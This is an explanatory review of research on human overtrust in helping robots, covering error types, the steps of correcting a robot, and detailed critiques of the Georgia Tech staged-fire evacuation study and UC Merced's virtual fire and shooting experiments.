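# Human overtrust in helping robots and how it makes robot errors worse

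## What overtrust is and what it takes to correct a robot

Overtrust in a robot means depending on it because one underestimates how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, or both. Researchers look for it mainly among people who use helping robots, such as guides, household machines and care robots. The person beside such a robot is often the only one who could catch its error. For example, a woman comes into her kitchen one morning wanting coffee. Her household robot has to work out what she wants to drink and decides on tea. It fills the kettle, sets out a mug and reaches for the tea tin. Nobody else is in the room, so only she can stop it.

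### Trust, following and overtrust

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a robot when a failure would cause them some loss. Following is the observed act of doing what the robot says or shows. People can follow a robot they don't trust. The woman may drink the tea because she is late for work, even if she has no confidence in the robot. Lee and See made much the same distinction in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and noted that workload, self-confidence or a shortage of time can lead people to rely on a machine more or less than they trust it.

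Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the robot is at the task. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They also asked how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the machine's functions. This matters because a kitchen robot can be excellent at handling boiling water and poor at guessing which drink someone wants. Someone who bases their trust in the whole robot on watching it pour will trust its pouring about the right amount and its guesses too much.

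Overtrust depends on risk as well as the robot's capability, since the same unreliable robot can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. In *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, Wagner and Nayyar (2018) therefore say that a person overtrusts when their trust does not match the true risk of the situation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* that such a person underestimates the harm that could come from following the robot's recommendation, the probability that the recommendation is faulty, or both.

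Let *p* be the chance that the robot is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the trouble of checking. If a check reliably catches the error, checking is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Overtrust does harm when a person's estimates put *p* × *L* below *c* but its true value is above *c*. Suppose the robot gets one request in twenty wrong. If it is serving hot drinks, that error rate hardly justifies standing over it. If it is laying out heart tablets, somebody should check every dose. A person who skips that check may have estimated *p* correctly and still overtrust the robot, because they have underestimated *L*.

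So following a robot isn't enough to show overtrust, because people also follow out of politeness or curiosity, or because they have nothing better to go on. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, show how hard overtrust can be to identify. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day the participants chose between an outing on which they could not phone home and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the feeding. The robot worked well until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the outings. Participants checked less often as the robot's successes accumulated.

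This behaviour may not all be overtrust, since weeks of faultless feeding justify a lower estimate of *p*. The stronger case for overtrust concerns *L*, because the possible loss was a cat's death, weighed against a day's sightseeing. Ullrich and colleagues treat the choice to use the robot as a proxy for trust, and acknowledge that some of the behaviour may simply be "mindless". The same caution applies to the best-known result in the field, a staged building fire in 2016 in which people followed a robot that had earlier made obvious errors. Researchers also have no shared standard for overtrust, and *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, criticised the field in 2021 for lacking both conceptual clarity and a common framework.

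### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The kitchen robot made its mistake in goal inference, which is estimating what a person wants. A robot can base that estimate on speech, on behaviour (she has taken out the milk) or on context (it is seven in the morning). Speech doesn't always make the goal clear. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the can on the left. If the speaker means the robot's left but the robot assumes the speaker's left, the misunderstanding may go unnoticed until the robot moves its arm.

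A wrong goal is one of several ways to fail, and the usual vocabulary for them comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who studied human error. His own interest began with a noisy cat. As Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, retells it, Reason was making tea when the cat howled for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts such events by asking whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether they achieved the desired outcome. Carried over to a robot that should be making coffee, with its program's plan in place of a human intention, the categories look like this:

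- **Slip**, an intended action done badly: the robot reaches for the coffee jar, and its gripper knocks the jar over.
- **Lapse**, an action left out or frozen: the robot boils the water and then stands still in front of the jar.
- **Mistake**, a well-executed action aimed at the wrong goal: the robot makes a very good cup of tea.

The tea counts as a planning failure, even though the plan was a good one for making tea, because what Reason calls mistakes include failures in choosing the objective as well as the means. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* makes this point in its summary of his scheme.

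Mistakes are the hardest of these to see. Reason called them "much harder to detect" because it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been. The woman in the kitchen knows that she wants coffee, which helps, but the robot's movements give her little to object to. It doesn't drop anything or stall, and it would fill a kettle and set out a mug for either drink. The first real evidence of the error is the tea tin, and by then she has watched a minute of competent work.

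In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. They measured how much each person expected the robot to succeed, on a scale from −5 to 5. Expectations fell by 3.40 points on average after a slip, in which the gripper pushed the bottle about, and by 2.46 after a lapse, in which the arm froze for fifteen seconds. They did not fall (+0.19) when the arm smoothly threw away a reusable thermos instead. Of the people who saw that video, 42% judged the task a success, although the bottle was still standing on the table.

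Each video had only about thirty viewers, and the evidence for a difference among the five failures was weak once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The thermos failure also lowered expectations the least. Expectations dropped by 0.67 when the arm threw away a stapler and by 1.68 when it put a marker in a mug. One explanation that Violette and colleagues offer is that a thermos resembles a bottle, since both hold something to drink. If that is right, tea in place of coffee is close to the hardest error to spot.

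### The four steps of a correction

An intervention is any act a person takes to stop, override or correct the robot, from saying "no, coffee" to pulling the plug. The person has to notice that something is wrong, attribute it to the robot and not to themselves, decide to intervene, and act in time. A correction can fail at any of these steps. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) uses a review of 52 studies to build a similar model, in which people perceive a failure, make sense of it and then try to solve it.

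People notice many robot errors. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. Of the 43 errors that occurred, 98% drew a visible reaction. The first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error could have been recognised, though the delays varied enormously. These results are limited evidence about the tea example, because a reaction could be no more than a smile and the errors that Stiber and colleagues describe are conspicuous. They include a dropped capsule and a button that the robot failed to press, but not a well-made cup of the wrong drink.

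**Attributing.** The woman who sees the tea tin may wonder whether she said "tea" without thinking, or whether the robot has a record that the coffee has run out. Her doubts are reasonable, since Honig and Oron-Gilad report that even trained roboticists often cannot trace a robot's symptoms to their cause. Some users of the hallway robot also mistook correct behaviour for a fault, such as when it picked up two cups at once, which it did by design so that the coffee would not be too hot to hold. Others made a mistake while trying to help, didn't realise it, and blamed the robot for the result.

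Krüger and colleagues asked 33 people to give a robot simple orders, such as putting a red bottle on a white plate, and to say "stop" if it went wrong. In half of the trials, screens in the robot's head showed a mirror image of whatever it was looking at, so people could see its next target before its arm moved. Participants stopped the robot somewhat earlier in these trials, after 9.5 seconds on average instead of 10.3. But the researchers had the impression that most people saw the robot look at the wrong plate and then waited for the arm to confirm the mistake. Waiting is defensible, since a glance may mean nothing, but it uses up the time in which stopping the robot causes little disruption. The participants had also been explicitly told to interrupt, an instruction that someone using a robot in her kitchen would not have.

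**Acting in time.** A person has to correct the robot before the water reaches the leaves, or the cup of tea is wasted. In other settings, a late correction can do more harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The robot also has to be able to respond to the correction. Krüger and colleagues used a robot that listened for words such as "stop", then put down whatever it was holding and stopped moving. The hallway coffee robot could not recognise help, although people physically stepped in after 44% of its errors.

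### How a person can make the error bigger

When a correction fails, the robot's error can grow. This growth is called amplification when it results from what the person does or fails to do, and it can happen in three ways.

The person may carry out the robot's error. For example, the robot guesses wrong and asks the woman to pour the water over the tea leaves, and she pours it and makes a pot of tea.

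She may instead give up a correct judgement. She wanted coffee, but she sees the robot making tea with apparent competence and concludes that tea must be the better idea, or that she asked for it. She has then discarded the one piece of information that could have exposed the error, which was her original wish for coffee. This can happen even if she takes no physical action.

Or she may still want coffee but accept the tea because the error is too minor to correct. This has no effect on the later behavior of a robot that does not learn, but one that treats her not objecting as approval will be more likely to conclude the next morning that she wants tea.

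### How researchers run these studies

A robot that fails on cue is difficult to build, so in many experiments a person secretly operates the robot, a method called Wizard of Oz. In *Helping or watching it happen*, Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026) analysed videos of 17 people playing tic-tac-toe against a humanoid robot, Epi, while an operator selected its pre-recorded movements. The players learned of the operator only afterwards. A person also steered the arm in the bottle experiment, and Violette and colleagues did not tell the viewers. The method lets researchers show everyone the same error at the same point. But the experimenter decides how often the robot fails, so there may be no true *p* by which to judge a participant's trust too high. Krüger and colleagues' robot ran on its own software, a language model, but they had told the model to misread certain labels.

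Comparison groups show what people would have done without the robot's influence. In Holbrook and colleagues' virtual-reality emergencies, one group's robot announces an emergency, says it will power down, and then shuts off. If people in that group chose the same route as those whose robot gave advice, the advice would not explain the choice.

Demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to do what they think the researchers want, are harder to rule out. A robot that a researcher has just introduced as a guide is a strong cue of this kind. Holbrook and colleagues try to weaken it. Before the emergency, their participants hear that they may roam anywhere, spend two minutes exploring with the robot trailing them, and learn that they can leave by any visible exit. This makes it less likely that people follow the robot only because they believe the simulation requires it. However, participants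 may still think that researchers running an experiment about a robot probably want them to pay attention to it.

The trust people report on questionnaires can also differ from the trust they act on. Violette and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by having participants bet money. They each started with ten dollars and staked two at a time, either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss, so anyone who chose the robot presumably gave it at least an even chance. However, the published scores multiply that choice by a confidence rating from 1 to 5, which is a questionnaire answer with no money at stake. Participants also learned after each video whether the experimenters had counted the attempt as a success, so even someone who thought the thermos was good enough had a reason to bet by the experimenters' standard.

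## The staged building fire at Georgia Tech

In 2016 a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, which it did badly in half of the cases. The team then staged a fire to see whether people would follow the same robot out of the building. Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner described the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They hoped that robots in high-rise buildings could one day point people to the exits, and before the experiment they worried that people would trust the robots too little. Robinette had expected that the team would first have to prove the robot trustworthy, the technology site Ubergizmo (2016) reported.

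### The walk, the smoke and the choice

The participants, mostly students, each received $10. The researchers told them they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. They did not mention an emergency.

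The robot was brightly coloured and had a sign on its side, unlit at first, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot". A hidden researcher steered it. In the main study, the robot took an efficient route to the conference room for 13 people and a roundabout route for 13 others, according to Wagner's slides on the team's work, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. On the roundabout route, according to Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot led the person into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before it got to the conference room.

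There the participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door shut. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the robot with its sign lit, its red lights on and its white arms serving as pointers. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could go that way or go back through the hallway to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

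All 26 people counted in the results followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo reported that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two others stayed in the room. If the two who stayed count as not following, the rate is 26 out of 28, or 93%.

The result is limited evidence about the effect of the robot's errors. Everyone in the well-guided group followed the robot too, so comparing the groups could not reveal a loss of trust too small to change what people did. The badly guided group also had only 13 people. If the true rate of following after a bad walk were 79%, all 13 would still follow about one time in twenty.

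### Three small variants

The team then tried other kinds of failure, with only a handful of people in each variant. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. Judging from the total of 42 volunteers that Georgia Tech reported, five people saw this, and they still followed the robot in the staged fire. A reader of Schneier's security blog, responding to his post about the experiment, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016), offered an innocent explanation. When a researcher takes charge of a broken robot and it later reappears in working order, people may reasonably assume that it has been fixed.

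In another variant, five people had a robot that was stuck in place. In the last one, the robot gave six people plainly wrong directions during the emergency, pointing them to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Larson reported in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots* that two of the six went into the room and two more stayed with the robot instead of evacuating. At most two, then, left the way they had come.

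The two who went into the dark room followed the robot's mistaken direction. The behavior of the two who stayed beside the robot is harder to interpret. They may have seen that the direction was wrong but didn't know where else to go, or they may have been waiting for a researcher to end the exercise.

Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the variant does show that people don't always follow the robot. In a passage that The Christian Science Monitor quoted, the team wrote that errors during the emergency were the only method they had found to stop people from following it. Errors a few minutes before the emergency had made no visible difference. One possible reason is that a blocked, dark room is evidence about the direction the person is being asked to take, while a detour on the way to a meeting is only evidence about the robot in general.

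### What participants said afterwards

In the survey after the fire, participants said they had trusted the robot. Motherboard's *Humans Trust Robots In a Simulated Emergency* reported that several gave the robot's sign as the reason, and Larson reported that they also saw the robot as an authority figure. More important for judging the result, Wagner's slides report that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, that their confusion scores changed noticeably, and that most had not noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot.

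The low realism scores weaken the case for calling this overtrust. A person who thinks the smoke comes from a machine correctly estimates that *L*, the loss if the robot is wrong, is close to zero. Such a person follows the robot without depending on it for anything important.

The unnoticed exit sign weakens the result in a different way. Participants who never saw it were not choosing between a marked exit and a robot with a bad record, which is how reports of the experiment usually present the decision. They could still remember the door they had come in by, but the route to it was full of smoke. Guide robots may be dangerous because they hold people's attention so well that people stop looking around, even if they don't think the robot is reliable.

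### The earlier experiments in virtual mazes

The team had good reason to expect a different result, because in two online experiments they submitted for publication in 2015, many participants stopped following a robot after it made errors. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them find the exit of a simulated office building in two rounds, each with a different layout. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit (about 30 seconds), wandered before finding it (about 90 seconds), or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It behaved the same way in both rounds. Between rounds, participants answered questions, including whether they had trusted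 the robot.

The first experiment, with 106 people, used money as the risk. Participants would earn a $1 bonus if they got out within 30 seconds, after which the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the first round, 85% chose the robot. In the second round, 25 of the 30 people it had led straight to the exit (83%) chose it again, as did 42 of the 60 it had guided badly (70%). This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Reported trust differed much more, with 80% of the well-guided group and 40% of the badly guided group saying that they had trusted the robot in their second choice.

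Many people used a robot they said they did not trust, and their comments help to explain why. Of the 42 who used a robot again after it had failed them, 15 gave curiosity as a reason. Others thought a poor guide was better than none, or that it would do better this time, and six had not realised that it had done badly. When participants ranked their motives, only about half put money first, and the rest named time or fun. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a small bonus may be a poor way to study trust under high risk.

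In the second experiment, the goal was survival instead. The 129 participants read that the study was about how people leave buildings in emergencies, and that they should act as they would in a real emergency. They "survived" only if they found the exit within 60 seconds, shown by a countdown in the middle of the screen. The robot now had waving arms and a sign that identified it as an emergency guide. In the first round, 70% chose to use the robot. Of the 30 who then had a good first round, 29 chose it again, compared with only about half of the 60 who had a bad one. Reported trust also fell after a bad first round.

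The kind of failure made no real difference in either experiment. A robot that wandered but eventually found the exit lost about as many followers as one that never got there.

The researchers had to drop some robot failures after pilot tests because participants took too long to recognise them. One robot searched the whole building except where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants did not understand that it was stuck. In the mazes, people gave up on the robot fairly readily once they knew it had failed, but they could take a long time to notice the failure if the robot kept moving with apparent purpose.

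### Danger, haste and physical presence

In the survival maze, about half of the people whom the robot had guided badly went back to it, while all 13 did in the smoke-filled building. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If half of all people stop following a robot that has just failed them, the probability that all 13 would follow it is about 1 in 8,000.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) suggests that felt danger could be the explanation. Wagner argues that people in emergencies are tense and confused and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. On this view, people are calm enough at a computer to hold a robot's bad guidance against it, but not in a smoky hallway. But he also notes that fight-or-flight responses occur only in people who believe they may be in danger, and the realism scores suggest that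 many participants didn't. The maze results also count against this explanation. When the stakes changed from a dollar to survival, fewer people chose the robot even in the first round, and many said they were unwilling to stake their survival on a machine. This is weak evidence about fear, because nobody's life was at risk and the researchers had changed the robot and the instructions at the same time, but it doesn't support the idea that higher stakes make people follow more.

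Time pressure is no better an explanation. People in the mazes faced a clock counting down in tenths of a second, and they still abandoned the robot.

There is more evidence that physical presence matters. A robot a few steps away is harder to ignore than one on a screen, and people kept following physical robots in later work. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed it overall. This supports the high rate in the 2016 fire, though the experiment didn't test whether people forgive a robot's earlier errors.

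Feeling present in an emergency may be enough for people to follow a robot, even if they are not physically there. In *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (2023), all nine participants followed a free-flying robot out of a space station in virtual reality. They reported a strong sense of presence, although the robot had no physical body. Nine people are too few to show whether feeling present is enough. According to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which reports on the same line of research, one reason for moving to virtual reality was that the physical experiments had left many factors unexplored.

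The robot's earlier mistake also differed between the mazes and the fire. In a maze, it failed to get someone to an exit in time and then offered to do the same job again. In the building, it failed to find a meeting room and then offered to do a more urgent job, which was its main purpose according to its sign. Schneier's readers disagreed about whether this difference should matter. One argued that a machine's failure at a secondary job is weak evidence of how well it does its main one. Another replied that the two jobs were essentially the same, since both required the robot to guide a person from one place to another.

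### Leading people out and handing them on

A later simulation is relevant to that argument because it copied the order of events in the building. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner recruited 480 people online. A robot guided each of them through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or with a needless figure of eight around an office. There, participants answered a question about how well the robot had performed. Then an emergency began, with a 40-second time limit.

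For half of the participants, one robot waited at the door and led them to the exit, stopping or coming closer if they did not follow. For the other half, three robots stood at junctions along the route, each pointing towards the next. Nayyar and Wagner call the first method shepherding and the second a handoff. The robots always directed people to the right. In half of the trials, a computer-generated crowd ran past to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away. Nayyar and Wagner counted a person as following the robot if they ended up in the corridor it indicated. Each percentage comes from about 60 people.

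| What the participant had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots hand people on |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 12% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the share of participants who followed the leading robot was 15 percentage points lower if it had made the earlier mistake. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size could be chance, and it is much smaller than the drop in the survival maze. So part of the contrast between the maze and the fire may come from the kind of error. Once the alarm goes off, people seem to give less weight to a robot getting lost on the way to a meeting than to one failing to reach an exit. Some participants may not have seen the detour as a failure, since only 64% of people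 in pilot tests rated the robot that made it as a bad guide.

With the crowd, the same mistake had a far larger effect, and the share of people who followed the robot fell from 45% to 12%. This may be because people can act on their doubts about a robot only if they have another source of guidance. The maze participants also had an alternative, because they knew from the instructions that about half of people survived without a robot. In the smoky Georgia Tech hallway, a participant who doubted the robot had nobody else to watch and only an exit sign that few people noticed.

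The crowd is still not a good corrective. Participants had no evidence that the people running left knew where they were going, so those who followed them instead of the robot had mostly exchanged one guide for another. Wagner's slides also list the crush at exits as a cause of heavy casualties, with the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as the example.

Handing people from one robot to the next worked badly even when the robots had made no mistake and nobody was running the other way. Wagner points out that evacuees may be unable to see the robot they are supposed to walk towards, which can confuse them. They also have to make a new decision at each junction without a robot beside them to prompt it. For these reasons, the 27% figure should not be read as healthy caution. When there was a crowd, about nine in ten of the people the robots tried to hand on followed the crowd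 instead.

This makes the 2016 result look even more unusual. The robot in the building also pointed the way with its arms, and all 26 participants followed it, while no more than 27% followed any pointing robot in the simulation. Wagner acknowledges that his group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments have had mixed results. Whatever causes the difference, how often people follow a robot on a screen is a poor guide to how often they follow one in a building.

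### Authority and the rival explanations

Georgia Tech's explanation was that the robot may have become an "authority figure" that people under time pressure were more likely to trust. The survey answers give this some support, since participants mentioned both the sign and the robot's authority. But one of Schneier's readers objected that "authority" can mean two things. The robot could be a source of information, which people follow because they think it knows where the fire is and which exits are open, or it could have the standing to give orders, which people obey as they might obey a police officer.

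Only the first kind of authority clearly leads to overtrust. Someone who overestimates what the robot knows underestimates *p*, the chance that it is wrong. Wagner took this view in the press release, saying that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than they really do. Someone who simply obeys the robot may have no view about *p*. They need different remedies, because telling people how often the robot fails might help the first person but not the second.

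The explanation remains a guess because the Georgia Tech team did not vary the robot's authority. Schneier wanted to know where the robot would rank among other guides, such as a man in a hazmat suit, a woman in a business suit or an obviously panicky student. The team did not test a human guide or a robot without the sign, though Robinette told Larson that he wanted to test a robot without the sign. The sign is unlikely to be enough by itself, since the robot in the survival maze had one too and lost about half of its followers after a failure. It may have had more influence in the building, where it lit up just as the alarm sounded, as if the robot had switched to the job it was built for.

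Wagner's later design principles for evacuation robots, published in 2021, include "Be authoritative", with police-style beacon lights and forceful gestures as possible means. He argues for this because people in real emergencies often fail to leave. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But such cues would work just as well when a robot is leading people the wrong way. Wagner's first principle, "Do no harm", is meant to prevent this by keeping robots out of buildings until their developers have shown them to be safe, so the protection depends on testing the robot rather than on the people who follow it.

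The team also offered alternative explanations, which The Christian Science Monitor summarised. Participants may have known they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought the experiment required it. As young university students, they may also have trusted technology more than other people do.

Disbelief in the fire has the best evidence, because the realism scores were low. Wagner warns that word of a sham emergency can also spread quickly among students on a campus, so researchers should finish within a few days.

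Demand characteristics such as politeness and the wish to complete the experiment could explain participants' behavior both before and during the fire. One of Schneier's readers watched a video of a young man following the robot in tight circles on the way to the conference room, and doubted that he thought this was the route. If he was just cooperating then, he probably still was when the smoke appeared. The dark-room variant suggests that this cooperation had limits, since at least some people stopped doing what the robot indicated when the directions made no sense. However, those who stood beside the robot and waited could also have been cooperating.

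The student sample is a limitation. Robinette told Larson that he wanted a larger one because most participants were of college age and had ties to Georgia Tech. The sample also makes the results harder to compare with those from the mazes, because the online participants were about 31 on average and presumably less attached to the university whose robot was guiding them.

The experiment also had no group without a robot, and some of the 26 might have gone to the back of the building anyway. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, and another of Schneier's readers observed that everyone learns to avoid smoke and take the nearest clear exit. Evacuees usually leave by the door they entered, which Georgia Tech cites as one reason for wanting guide robots. But the evidence for that habit comes from other fires in other buildings, so we can't tell from it how many people would have walked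 into this smoke. Robinette had made this kind of comparison in an early simulation, reported in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, in which each of 15 volunteers completed one run without a robot and six with one. Holbrook and colleagues later used their powered-down robot for the same purpose.

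## The virtual fire and shooting at UC Merced

Colin Holbrook's group at the University of California, Merced (UC Merced) later used that powered-down robot in a much larger experiment. About 300 students took part, according to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026). The researchers put them in a virtual building that either caught fire or came under attack by a gunman. Some students had a robot that led them towards the danger, and others had one that switched itself off. Of the students whose robot gave directions, 59% followed it past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire, while everyone whose robot switched itself off sought safety. The study appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* and reached the news in December 2026.

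*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes the problem with staged emergencies that led the group to choose virtual reality. People may panic and hurt themselves if a fake fire is convincing, but their behaviour reveals little about real fires if it isn't.

### The laboratory and the two buildings

Holbrook and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2023 protocol, which covers only the shooting. Each participant first met a physical robot in the laboratory, either a humanoid or a much less human-looking machine. In the group's 2022 design, the two robots were RoboThespian, a full humanoid, and Emergie, a pair of arms on a small wheeled base. The robot explained that they would tour possible new campus buildings together and that the participant would give feedback on them.

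It also said that a separate program, which it did not control, would choose the buildings and events at random. This matters because a participant who thought the robot knew what would happen would have had a good reason to follow its advice. When asking for consent, the research assistants had mentioned that the events might include life-threatening emergencies.

The participant then sat in a swivelling chair and put on a headset and shoe attachments that let them walk by sliding their feet. The headset showed a copy of the laboratory, with the furniture and the robot in their real positions and a red stapler on a desk. The robot directed them to a part of the room they had not seen in real life, where a lift took them to the first building.

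Here they learned that they could roam freely and leave by any visible exit. At the end of the visit, the robot asked each participant to lead the way out through whichever exit they liked, so everyone had practised choosing an exit and leaving through it, with the robot following, before anything went wrong. By then they had also rated how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

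In the second building, the robot gave another tour, got lost twice and acknowledged its confusion. The participant then rated the robot again, which gave the researchers a rating from after the errors but before the emergency, which began a few seconds later.

In the shooting, the participant hears shots and screams and sees a bystander killed, and a floor-to-ceiling window shatters nearby. A large whiteboard in the room offers a good hiding place. The robot asks the participant to follow it and then makes a series of bad recommendations. First it has them hide when they could escape through nearby exits. Finally it tries to lead them to a distant exit close to the gunman, although they have seen several people escape through the nearer ones.

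The final study also included a fire, which the group had sketched in its 2022 design. In that design, smoke fills the building, bystanders collapse, and the robot leads the participant through smoky corridors and away from clearly marked exits. In the final version, participants smelled smoke from a device around their neck and felt warmth from a heater. For the shooting, the researchers recorded their own screams and the sound of breaking glass.

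The 2023 protocol described a harsher plan, in which a full-body suit would electrically stimulate participants' muscles and nerves so that a simulated injury caused real pain. Smell and warmth may make a fire more convincing, but unlike pain, they add no consequence for a wrong turn.

### How many people followed

홍 reports that 69% of participants followed the humanoid into danger and 49% followed the other robot. These figures average 59%, so the overall figure appears to cover only the people whose robot gave directions, split about equally between the two robots. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also puts the overall result at nearly three in five.

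The planned measure of overtrust in the 2023 protocol was how far people followed the whole series of bad recommendations. The reported 59% counts only people who passed a safe place on their way towards danger, so it presumably excludes someone who hid when the robot told them to but refused to walk towards the gunman.

Even so, such a person may have lost time. In one of the lab's studies, more than half of the participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of the lab. Waiting is a less dramatic way to follow a robot's error, and probably an easier one, because the person doesn't have to do anything.

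About four in ten people did not follow the robot into danger, including slightly more than half of those with the less human-looking robot. At Georgia Tech, everyone counted in the main result followed the robot. One likely reason is that the Georgia Tech robot pointed to an exit that could well have been safe, while people at UC Merced could see or hear the danger they were walking towards. In this respect, the UC Merced robot was more like the one that pointed to a dark, blocked room, which most people did not enter.

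Other people's behavior seems to have protected participants less than in an earlier simulation. In Nayyar and Wagner's online office, few people followed a robot that had got lost earlier if a crowd was running the other way. In the virtual shooting at UC Merced, participants saw people escape through the nearby exits, which is better evidence than a crowd running out of sight. But most participants still followed the robot, at least when the researchers counted the fire and the shooting together. They had met the robot in person and spent some time walking around with it, and either could have made it harder to abandon.

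The study can't show how much the robot's two errors reduced following, because it had no comparison group whose robot guided them well. Some of the people who broke away may have done so because the robot had got lost. The robot also admitted its errors, which can win back some trust. The study therefore shows only that many people follow a robot that has recently got lost and admitted it.

### The robot that switched itself off

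Everyone in the group whose robot powered down left or hid. Even if that group had only 30 people, it would be unlikely that more than about one in ten people would fail to seek safety in this situation, so chance cannot explain the contrast with the 59%.

None of the UC Merced students with the switched-off robot wandered about or stayed where they were, as we would expect some to do if they had thought the fire or the shooting was a joke. This weakens the objection that participants didn't take the emergency seriously, which was hard to answer at Georgia Tech because participants there gave the emergency low scores for realism.

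The comparison also shows that participants could find the exits and hiding places without help and understood what they were for. The layout of the building did not lead people towards the danger, a possibility that the Georgia Tech experiment had not ruled out.

This experiment is strong evidence for the second of the three ways a person can make a robot's error bigger, giving up a correct judgement. People left to themselves made a safe choice, so most of those who walked towards the flames would presumably have chosen safely too if the robot had not asked them to follow. However, the researchers did not watch individuals form a plan and then drop it, and some participants may never have formed a judgement because the robot spoke first. This could be just as bad for someone relying on a home robot, since a person who has not thought about what to do has nothing to compare the robot's suggestion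 with.

The comparison with the switched-off robot leaves two doubts. People who seek safety know what to do in a fire, but they are not necessarily afraid, since video game players run from fire too. Those players will also often follow a character who says "follow me". The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against indifference than against the possibility that participants were playing along.

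If the robot held people's attention as it did at Georgia Tech, the guided groups may also have missed exits that were easy to see for people without a robot. The headset tracked participants' eyes, so the researchers could check whether those who followed the robot had looked at an exit first.

Besides ending its advice, a robot that powers down announces the emergency and makes clear that the participant will get no further help. This may push people to act for themselves, which could explain some of the difference between the groups. A robot that stayed on and said nothing would be a cleaner comparison. A comparison with a human guide who had got lost twice would also help, because people might follow any guide they had spent the past few minutes walking with.

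### Obedience to the experiment

Holbrook's group took more care than most to stop people from following the robot only because they thought they had to. But the robot still told participants how the study worked, directed them to the lift, and took them on two tours. By the time the shooting started, they had spent most of their time in the simulation doing what it told them, and had led the way only briefly. Some may have heard "follow me" as one more instruction from the researchers.

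The difference between the two robots suggests that obedience to the experimenters is not the whole explanation. Both robots gave instructions in the same setting and for the same researchers, but 20 percentage points more people followed the humanoid. If people were only obeying the experimenters, the robot's shape should have mattered little, unless the humanoid seemed to speak for them with more authority. Obedience could still account for much of the 49% who followed the other robot.

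Holbrook told UC Merced that his group wants to understand when people stop feeling personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". A person who hands over responsibility to whatever seems to be in charge might also do so in an office or at home, where it would be just as dangerous. In contrast, a student who follows a robot to please a researcher would not have that reason to follow it in a real fire.

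### Virtual danger and student volunteers

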